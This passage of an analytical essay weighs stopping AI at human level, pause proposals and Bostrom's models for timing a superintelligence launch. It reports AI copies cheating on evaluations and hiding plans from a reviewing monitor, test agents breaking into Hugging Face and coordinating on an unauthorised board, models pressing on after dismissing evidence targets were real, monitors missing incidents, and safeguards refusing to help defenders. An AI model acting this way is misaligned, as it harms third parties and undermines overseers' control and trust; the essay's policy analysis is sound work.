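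The fixes may have had side effects. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the small models became worse at following instructions after each of the ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. None of these drops was statistically significant, but the test could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The later title is fairer because it omits "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

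A smaller experiment comes closer to what a slower path would need, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, whereas the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence could be enormous.

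These results support the fast part of Bostrom's sequence, at least for faults that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues also give a reason to expect the later slowdown. Their copies could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training. Some faults, though, may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If every attempt took two days, five copies would make five attempts in the same 48 hours. Developers can measure improvements in ability more easily than improvements in safety, so ability could improve faster.

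The copies also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in a few they tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. The monitors caught these attempts, and none of them became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that the copies weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so we can learn little from the low figure about an AI that tries harder.

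### Work that nobody can score

Benchmarks can't settle the most important question in alignment, which is whether a new model is safe enough to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could go badly wrong here. AI agents could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the agents wanted to deceive anyone.

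Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice but leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Even if every result is correct, people could combine them wrongly. Suppose five safety tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. All five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases if the tests are independent, but once in five if they share one blind spot.

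Copies of one model did tend to produce similar ideas in the August experiment, where 98% of the methods they proposed for one fault used the same basic approach.

Bowkis and colleagues note that science usually corrects its bad judgements through further experiments. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But developers who wrongly judge a dangerous AI to be safe may discover the error only after releasing it.

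Spending time at human level helps with this problem only up to a point. If developers release a human-level AI by mistake, they will probably survive to learn from it and correct the mistake. That process can't work for the first superintelligence strong enough to take control, so anyone who goes on to superintelligence must still make one judgement that later experience can't correct. Avoiding that judgement is a real advantage of stopping permanently at human level.

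### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test accessed other companies' systems without permission in several incidents. In the most serious one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (Gold, 2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a security test, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew where the attack came from. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

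Anthropic found four incidents of its own. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. The company first thought the models had sincerely mistaken real systems for simulated ones. After a closer look, it concluded that they had recklessly kept going after explaining away evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from the same point.

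The failures of the checks were at least as worrying as the behaviour. Anthropic's audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe. The earliest incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing worse. Some of the monitors it tested afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Copies of a human-level AI would produce far more records, and people would depend on similar monitors to read them.

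Other reports suggest that the problem is wider. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that models from both companies behaved deceptively and did harmful things in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that companies and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents. That number is hard to interpret because many of the incidents could be trivial.

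These incidents are strong evidence that systems well below superintelligence aren't safe by default, but weaker evidence about how often they would cause harm in ordinary use. The models were doing hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic also found no sign that its own models had goals beyond the exercise.

The incidents also support the argument that mistakes at this level are recoverable. The companies investigated, told the victims and changed their tests. When Anthropic simulated its most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, which is still far too high. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

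### What the slower path adds to risk

While AI stays at human level, the world may have new AI-designed weapons without the best defences against them. The longer this lasts, the more time criminals and rival states have to use those weapons. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall, because new treatments take years to reach most people.

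Safeguards can make this imbalance worse. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face was under attack, Anthropic's models refused to help because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese company's model instead. Attackers who remove the safeguards from their own models don't have this problem.

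Concentrated power is another danger. Today, a leader who wants to seize control of a country needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Millions of obedient AI copies could do much of their work. Successful alignment makes this danger greater, because the copies do what their owner intends. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and the risk of a coup may be higher.

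The slower path also relies on large groups of copies, which may be harder to align than single agents. In one study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

Finally, a long pause could end with a dangerous jump in AI capability. If the computing power a developer can afford doubled every two years during a ten-year pause, the developer would have 32 times as much at the end, even without better algorithms. Human-level AI might then turn into superintelligence so quickly that nobody had time to study the stages in between. To avoid this, developers would have to end the pause gradually.

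### Before, at and after human level

Suppose that launching superintelligence immediately carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, that one year of research on human-level AI would reduce this to 12%, and that each year of waiting carries a 0.5% risk of an equally bad disaster from another source. Waiting one year would reduce the total risk from 20% to 12.4%. If ten more years of research reduced the risk from superintelligence only to 10%, the total would rise to 14.8%. But if the risk from other sources were 0.1% a year, the longer wait would be safer, with a total risk of 11%, compared with 12.1% for the one-year wait. These numbers are invented and leave out the people who die of ageing. The example illustrates why a short period at human level is easier to defend on safety grounds than a long one, especially if Bostrom is right that most of the safety progress comes early.

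Slowing down before human level has different benefits. Researchers can't yet study the systems that worry them most, but companies can fix known faults. Better isolation of the test environments would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and that doesn't require human-level AI. Governments would also have more time before criminals and armies could get human-level AI. But Bostrom worries that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and then refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

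Stopping at human level gives researchers the most useful systems that people can still check fairly well. But the dangers of the interim period last as long as the stop does. If the risk of a disaster were 0.5% a year, it would reach 39% over a century, and at 0.1% a year it would reach almost 10%. A permanent stop is therefore safer than superintelligence only if people keep the other dangers very low, or if superintelligence would remain extremely dangerous.

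Slowing down after human level means building slightly stronger systems one at a time and using each to help assess the next. Small steps make it more likely that what researchers learn from one system applies to its successor, but they also require researchers to make more correct judgements. If each judgement has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that ten are all correct is only about 60%, and the later ones concern systems that people understand less well. However, the stronger systems might provide the defences that human-level AI lacks. How small the steps should be depends on whether safety research advances faster than the danger from new systems grows. The experiments of 2026 measured only the easier part of safety research.

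## Whether development would stop at human level

The benefits of stopping at human level depend on developers stopping there. A human-level AI could do AI research as well as biology, so each model could help build a better one. A company that wanted only a million artificial biologists might end up with a superintelligence a few years later, or a competitor might build one.

### How AI speeds up AI research

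AI researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes between AI that helps people develop new models and full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Companies already use AI to help develop models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's latest essay, he calls the full version "dangerous and ill-advised" and thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon.

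Whether AI research keeps accelerating once AI does it depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and making it twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips, so twice as many researchers work on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and progress speeds up until something else limits it. If each takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. The dividing line is a factor of two, and nobody knows whether AI research is above or below it.

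The copies also need chips for experiments, because ideas for training a better model have to be tested. If ten times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a tenth as many for experiments. Extra copies would therefore help less and less until the company bought more hardware.

The latest measurements suggest that AI has begun to speed up its own development but still depends on people. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 1.35 times. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real gain may be larger. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, but Anthropic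 has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

OpenAI's agents still need people's help with long projects because they succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. At that rate, they would complete a project of ten such tasks in a row without help about once in 2,400 attempts. An agent that noticed its own failures could try again, but models still lack the judgement to notice them.

That could change quickly. The share of research that Claude leads grew more than 25-fold in six months, and OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. There may be little time between an AI that can run a biology programme and one that can improve itself.

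### Pausing now or at human level

Some people want to pause AI only when it reaches human level, because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and will help with safety research. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that governments and companies would find it much harder to pause then than now.

His most obvious reason is that human-level AI would be extremely profitable, and the companies that owned it would lobby hard against a pause. A commenter added that stock-market listings could affect how hard it is to pause. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion in the largest listing ever, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language news report. Its shares then rose 16% on the day it announced a six-week delay in training its next model. This is weak evidence that investors tolerate caution,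 because a broker recommended the shares the same day and they also joined a major index. Even if investors accept a short delay, they might not accept a permanent stop.

Dickens also expects secret research to become easier. AI that can speed up safety work can also speed up other AI research, probably by more, because improvements in ability are easier to measure. Research that once took a team of experts might then take one person in a garage. A rough calculation supports this. If each copy of the AI needs 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, as in the earlier estimate for a large language model, a hundred copies could run on about half of one modern rack of AI chips, even at a tenth of its theoretical speed. An inspector could easily miss that. A million copies would need about 5,600 racks and 670 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. The hundred copies would still need far more chips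 to train a large model, so hardware limits would slow their research, but they could keep looking for better algorithms.

His third reason applies mainly to a company that pauses alone. Its leaders would certainly lose profit by pausing and might kill everyone by continuing, and Dickens doubts that they could judge the risk rationally under that pressure. He adds that cheap artificial workers might change society so much that plans made beforehand would no longer work.

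Dickens admits that public opinion could outweigh all this. Many people already dislike AI, and they would dislike it far more if it took their jobs. The political will for a pause doesn't exist today, but mass unemployment might create it. He hopes this happens, but doesn't think anyone should wait for it.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, has also argued for pausing as soon as possible, and Dickens presents his argument as an addition to hers. Passing laws takes time, which is another reason to start early. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold during two years of negotiation, from a working week to roughly two working years. Dickens concedes that by the time governments were ready to pause "as soon as possible", AI might already be at human level.

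Bostrom recommends almost the opposite order: moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down, because he expects each month of pausing to do the most good once researchers have the real system. The two arguments are compatible, since a late pause could be more useful but less likely to happen. If a late pause were half as likely as an early one, it would have to reduce the risk by more than twice as much to be the better choice. Dickens gives good reasons to think a late pause would be less likely, but nobody has estimated by how much.

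### How governments could enforce a limit

Aguirre has one of the more complete schemes for stopping short of superintelligence. It has four parts:

1. Companies measure and report how much computation they use to train and run AI, and others can verify the figures.
2. Governments set hard caps on both.
3. Anyone who builds AI that is highly autonomous, very general and superhumanly capable is strictly liable for the harm it causes.
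4. Regulators demand more proof of safety from more dangerous systems, and leave simple or specialised ones mostly alone.

The scheme relies on only a handful of companies making advanced AI chips. Governments could use those companies to find out who has the chips, and require chips that enforce the caps themselves, much as a phone can refuse to run unapproved software. Because the cap on training limits how capable a model can become and the cap on running it limits how fast it can work, the scheme is unusually well suited to stopping development at human level.

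However, a cap on training computation would have to keep falling, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose a government sets the cap at a tenth of the computation that would produce superintelligence today. If the amount needed halves every nine months, it will fall to the cap in two and a half years. A cap also doesn't affect models that people have already copied. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive.

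Under strict liability, developers pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Aguirre would exempt developers of more limited, controllable systems, which would give companies a financial reason to build such tools. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's milder proposal, under which companies would pay only if they had failed to take reasonable care. Either rule could deter ordinary accidents, but neither gives enough protection against the largest ones. Nobody could sue if everyone died, and even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. At a million dollars each, that is $80 trillion, more than fifty times Anthropic's value when it listed.

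Amodei would rather limit abilities than computation. His proposed law would let regulators stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities passed certain thresholds, unless its safeguards had improved to match. According to Diario TI, he leaves a qualified agency to set the thresholds and suggests none himself. Such thresholds track the danger more closely than a cap on computation does, but they are harder to check. A regulator can count chips before training starts, but has to test a model's abilities afterwards, and the model might hide them.

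Under the same law's speed limit, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next one for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Even if training took no time, the company could then repeat this cycle at most four to six times a year. This would give people time to study each model, but it wouldn't limit how much better each one was than the last, so human-level AI could still become superintelligence, though later than it otherwise would.

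OpenAI has proposed a ceiling on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies could raise it one level at a time after proving that they had safeguards for the next, starting with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, or how well it predicts the next piece of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. UA.News notes that OpenAI gives the government no role and names no penalty for a company that exceeds the ceiling. Since the ceiling would start above human level and rise, the proposal is a plan for reaching superintelligence slowly.

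Companies could also agree to pause together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the related work and tells the others, who stop too. Researchers then study the problem and add precautions, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety standards. The obstacle is competition law, because rivals who agree to slow down may be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether joint slowing would be legal. A law could remove that doubt and would also bind companies that did not want to join.

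No national law binds other countries. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first and then seek agreements with China, while keeping their controls on chip exports. Toda's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that this approach is too narrow for a danger to the whole world. It recommends a process in the UN General Assembly, inspections that draw on decades of arms control experience, and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Bostrom describes a smaller bargain in which America and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. This is much easier to verify, since idle data centres use little power. But the bargain suits a short pause better than a permanent stop, because people would not leave those data centres idle permanently when they could use them for medicine and other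 purposes.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They work through four main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The rules miss their target | Companies do paperwork instead of reducing risk. AI work moves underground, abroad or into the military. Countries cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. |
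| The politics turn against safety | A pause comes too early and looks pointless. People ignore the warnings, nothing happens, and those who gave them lose credibility. Some campaigners become violent. AI companies close ranks against safety researchers. Governments notice how much AI matters and race harder. |
| The world gets worse in the meantime | A recession makes people fight over what is left. Dangers from existing AI and other sources continue. States build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause. |
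| The pause ends badly or never ends | Better chips and algorithms pile up and cause a sudden jump in ability. A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban. |

These dangers don't all add up, because some of them exclude each other. A pause that lets work continue abroad can't also prevent superintelligence forever, and enforcement strict enough to stop secret research might itself lead to a system of control. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list is useful for designing a pause but doesn't show that pausing is a mistake.

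Bostrom explains in a footnote how a pause could become permanent without anyone wanting it to. He compares the people who decide when to launch superintelligence to a swimmer at the edge of a cold lake who intends to jump in, but always a minute from now. They might keep putting off the launch, especially if they were always too young and healthy to be in a hurry. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single international authority would have no competitors. Someone who prefers human-level AI to superintelligence may not mind a permanent pause. For people who are dying, it would be a disaster only if human-level AI failed to end ageing.

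How a pause comes about also affects which of the dangers are likely. Bostrom compares three kinds:

- The leading developer gives up some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is the least likely to do lasting harm.
- A government imposes a moratorium. It can last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk that the work moves to the military.
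- Countries agree on a worldwide ban. With good inspections it could prevent a military exemption, but it is also the most likely to become permanent.

Stopping development at human level would need something close to the worldwide ban, because the other two kinds of pause end when a rival company or country catches up. Bostrom puts the leading company's advantage at a few months, so the kind of pause he finds safest would be far too short. It also isn't clear which company leads.

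### What companies did in 2026

Every pause so far has been short and voluntary. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that no formal agreement stopped any AI company from overtaking the others.

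In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". He stated that training would continue, and that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace.

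Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since appeared in outside tests. OpenAI may have used the pause to fix the problem, but its models kept improving.

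Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no accident forced it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. CEO Dario Amodei says the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by then. The company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to research the next one. That would still allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, so the wait is mostly a trial of the idea of pausing between models.

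The delay is also only partial, because smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One company's pause can therefore give its researchers time to work on safety while the best available AI keeps improving.

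The promise to let in outside evaluators has had mixed results too. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi writes that neither it nor OpenAI gives them an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a company could satisfy a law on risk reports without taking it seriously. Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and another for its own use.

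Several critics distrust the motives for slowing down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while AI is under close public scrutiny. The journalist Reed Albergotti notes that slowing down could help the companies financially, since each new model costs more than the last. Jensen Huang sees no need to slow down, but his company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if there were fewer new models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. This problem is serious for any permanent stop, because those officials would have power over AI indefinitely.

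None of these companies has offered to stop at human level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first would disappear if every country paused. The second is a much weaker argument against stopping at human level if human-level AI could provide most of the benefits, including longer lives. The third, then, matters most, and thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it. thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if everyone joined.

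Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but nobody has yet tested a promise of that size. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will give up weeks of progress, sometimes without an accident forcing them to, which many people would have doubted a year earlier. Giving up the next stage of AI altogether would be a far greater sacrifice, and the other companies would have to make it too. Anthropic will face a modest test in January, when it must decide whether its safety work is good enough while Google's newest models are already on sale.

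## How long it is worth waiting

If Anthropic's six-week delay postponed the end of ageing by six weeks, about seven million people would die in the meantime at the present rate. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 0.09 percentage points, because a reduction of that size would also save about seven million lives in expectation. Bostrom uses models to make this comparison for waits of any length. In most of them, people go on dying at today's rate until someone launches superintelligence, so the results would be very different if human-level AI extended people's lives first.

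### The highest risk worth taking

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, unless the launch kills everyone immediately. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. So x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

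The limit is this high because a successful launch would give people 35 times as much life. It falls quickly if the gain is smaller. Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

The limit also falls if people have a better alternative to superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't work out this case for the simple model, but the same rule applies. If human-level AI already gave people 400 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 400/1,400, or 71%. If it gave them 1,400 years, the limit would be zero, because superintelligence would add danger without extending their lives.

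Human-level AI would probably need time to end ageing, and some people would die before it did. Suppose people face a 2.5% risk of death each year until then, a rate at which they would live another 40 years on average, and afterwards have the risk of a healthy young adult. The table compares waiting for human-level AI to end ageing with having a superintelligence that would end it immediately.

| When human-level AI ends ageing | Average remaining life | Highest risk worth taking |
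|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,400 years | 0% |
| In 10 years | 1,099 years | 21% |
| In 20 years | 865 years | 38% |
| In 30 years | 682 years | 51% |
| In 50 years | 430 years | 69% |
| Never | 40 years | 97% |

The limit depends on the gap between the two dates. If superintelligence needed seven years of clinical trials and human-level AI took ten years longer, the limit would still be about 21%.

These limits are too high for short gaps, because a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death gives the right average but puts too many deaths in the near future. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, but only 62 million actually die each year. Half the world's people are younger than their early thirties, and most of them won't die for decades. At the actual rate, about 15% of people would die in 20 years, so the limit for a 20-year gap would be roughly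 15% instead of 38%.

Better lives could raise the limit again. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the original limit would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if human-level AI had already ended ageing, the same assumption would raise the limit from zero to 50%. The case for launching superintelligence would then depend on how much it could improve life beyond what human-level AI had already achieved.

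### The best time to launch

People can also launch superintelligence later, after safety research has made it less dangerous. Bostrom's timing formula uses four quantities:

- p₀ is the risk of extinction if someone launches superintelligence today.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m₀ is people's mortality hazard before the launch. Bostrom uses 0.025.
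- m₁ is their hazard after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.

The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

To see why the formula holds, suppose the risk has fallen to p and people are considering one more year of research. A share m₀ of them would die during that year. A launch would have given each of those people a long life with probability 1 − p, so waiting costs m₀(1 − p) long lives per person. Research lowers the risk by about rp, which saves that many long lives. People also get to live through the year of waiting, and one year is worth m₁ of a life that lasts 1/m₁ years. The best moment to launch is when the cost equals the benefits:

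m₀(1 − p) = rp + m₁

Solving for p gives a target risk of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). While the risk is above this target, another year of research is worth the deaths that occur during the delay, but once it falls below, people should launch. The formula for t* gives the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to the target.

If the initial risk is 20% and research lowers it by 10% a year, the risk would reach the target of 18.6% in about eight months. Waiting another year from then would deprive about 2% of people of their long lives and save about as many.

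Higher initial risks justify longer waits. At the same rate of progress, Bostrom finds a best wait of 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50% and 13.8 years for 80%. The best wait is short when progress is either very fast or very slow. If a 50% risk fell by 90% a year, the best wait would be only 1.7 years. If it fell by 1% a year, launching immediately would be best, because too many people would die during a wait that barely reduced the risk. In the model, never launching is best only in extreme cases, such as a 99% risk that never falls.

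The eight-month wait depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption of a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death. Deciding whether to wait one more year requires only the share of people who would die in that year, currently about 0.8%. With that figure, the target risk falls from 18.6% to 6.4%, and the best wait rises from eight months to almost 11 years. The best wait would be a little shorter in practice because people's risk of death rises as they age. By this formula, waiting about a decade can be worthwhile even if human-level AI does nothing for medicine.

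### If human-level AI extends lives first

Suppose human-level AI cut the mortality hazard to 0.0025 a year, which would give people an average of 400 more years of life. With the same initial risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait would be about 24 years, and the risk at launch would be 1.7%. The table gives the formula's results for other life expectancies.

| Average remaining life without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
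|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.7 years | 18.6% |
| 80 years | 6.6 years | 10.0% |
| 200 years | 15.6 years | 3.9% |
| 400 years | 23.7 years | 1.7% |
| 1,000 years | 40.9 years | 0.3% |
| 1,400 years | No limit | – |

As m₀ gets closer to m₁, superintelligence can extend life by less and less, so the target risk approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The wait grows slowly at first, because each tenfold reduction in risk takes about 22 years of research.

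These waits assume that people's lives get longer right away. If the treatments came later, people would have to choose between launching soon and waiting for the treatments. At Bostrom's 2.5% hazard, the full 24-year wait gives people a longer life expectancy than launching early only if treatments good enough for 400 years arrive within about seven years. At the actual death rate of 0.8%, the treatments could take up to about 16 years to arrive.

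Bostrom doubts that AI close to human level would lower death rates that quickly, because clinical trials are slow. He adds that AI's other benefits could hardly make up for this, since ageing and disease now cause most deaths. Even Insilico's lung drug needs about nine years to get from molecule to approval, and a treatment that gave people 400 years would be a far greater achievement. Seven years is probably too short, but 16 is harder to rule out.

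Brain preservation could also reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. If everyone who died had a 40% chance of revival after a successful launch, it would be worth waiting about five years instead of eight months. Bostrom's models leave this out, which makes little difference while so few people choose preservation.

### Impatience, better lives and early safety gains

In Bostrom's fuller models, the best wait is usually much shorter than 24 years, even for people who have stopped ageing. One reason is discounting, which means counting later years for less. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life that is 23 years away counts half as much as a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only 33 present years, while one of 40 years is worth 18. The longer life is therefore worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth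 taking to get it falls from 97% to 44%.

Discounting the future alone raises the 24-year wait before launching superintelligence to 26 years. Assuming alone that life will be twice as good after the launch lowers it to 22 years. Together, the two assumptions cut the wait to four and a half years, because someone who discounts the future wants the better life soon, and the small remaining risk of death from ageing hardly affects the decision.

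Even if human-level AI ended ageing completely, the same two assumptions would limit how long it is worth waiting. The formula then gives 5.4 years at a 3% discount rate and 10.7 years at 1.5%.

In Bostrom's comparison, "twice as good" is relative to life before superintelligence, which human-level AI could greatly improve. If superintelligence made life only 10% better than life with human-level AI, the four-and-a-half-year wait would become 17 years. Nobody knows how large the difference would be, and it affects the result more than almost anything else.

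People who value each extra year less the more years they already have would be slightly more cautious. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He uses estimates from health economics which imply that 35 times as many years are worth about 14 times as much. In his model with discounting and better lives, this adjustment raises the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

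Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest soon after AGI exists. In one of his scenarios, AGI is ready now and the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% after 1.3 years but would still be about 8% after 6.3 years. The table shows the pauses he calculates for this scenario, assuming life is twice as good after the launch.

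| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 3% | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Today's | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| As if ageing had ended | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| As if ageing had ended | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

At an initial risk of 20% and a discount rate of 3%, ending ageing makes no difference to the best length of pause. This is the strongest objection to the 24-year figure. But it depends on safety research slowing almost to a stop, and the slow rates of progress assumed for later years are guesses. If human-level AI could keep reducing the risk by 10% a year for decades, a long wait would do much more good.

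In this kind of model, speeding up the development of AGI can also be best. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the initial risk is 20%. If people could have AGI immediately, their best choice in the model would be to build it now, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they waited the full five years and launched without a pause, and they would get the fast early safety gains sooner. But the calculation assumes that hurrying doesn't make AGI more dangerous. Companies in a hurry might skip safety work or choose a riskier design, which could make the faster route worse.

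If tests can show how risky a system is, it is better to decide when to launch based on their results than to fix a date in advance. With AGI ready now and the initial risk unknown, Bostrom finds that testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to just over five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster safety progress, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner, but slightly raises the risk. The gains are small partly because the tests in the model are infrequent and not very sensitive. Better tests would help more, whether or not human-level AI had ended ageing.

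### Doubts about the inputs

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Nobody knows the initial risk or how fast research could lower it. Because of these two inputs, people who accept the formula could still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

The 1,400-year figure is also uncertain. Suppose human-level AI ended ageing, but only superintelligence could offer emulation with backups and an average life of 14,000 years. The highest risk worth taking would be 90% without discounting, but 2% at a discount rate of 3%, because almost all the extra years are too far away to count for much. Bostrom's choice of 1,400 years is therefore cautious for people who value distant years as much as near ones, but makes little difference to people who discount them.

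Bostrom measures risk as the chance of extinction, or more generally as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If half of such systems would kill everyone and the other half nobody, a 40% chance of misalignment would count as a 20% risk. This lower risk makes launching look better, unless life under a misaligned AI would be worse than death.

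The best wait also varies widely with age, which a world average doesn't show. In a rich country, the yearly risk of death is roughly 0.1% at age 30, 1% at 60 and 6% at 80. If that risk doubles every seven years, and the risk from launching again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 16 years for the 30-year-old and five for the 60-year-old, while the 80-year-old does best with an immediate launch. Human-level AI could reduce this conflict between age groups by treating old people first, since they have the most to lose from a long wait.

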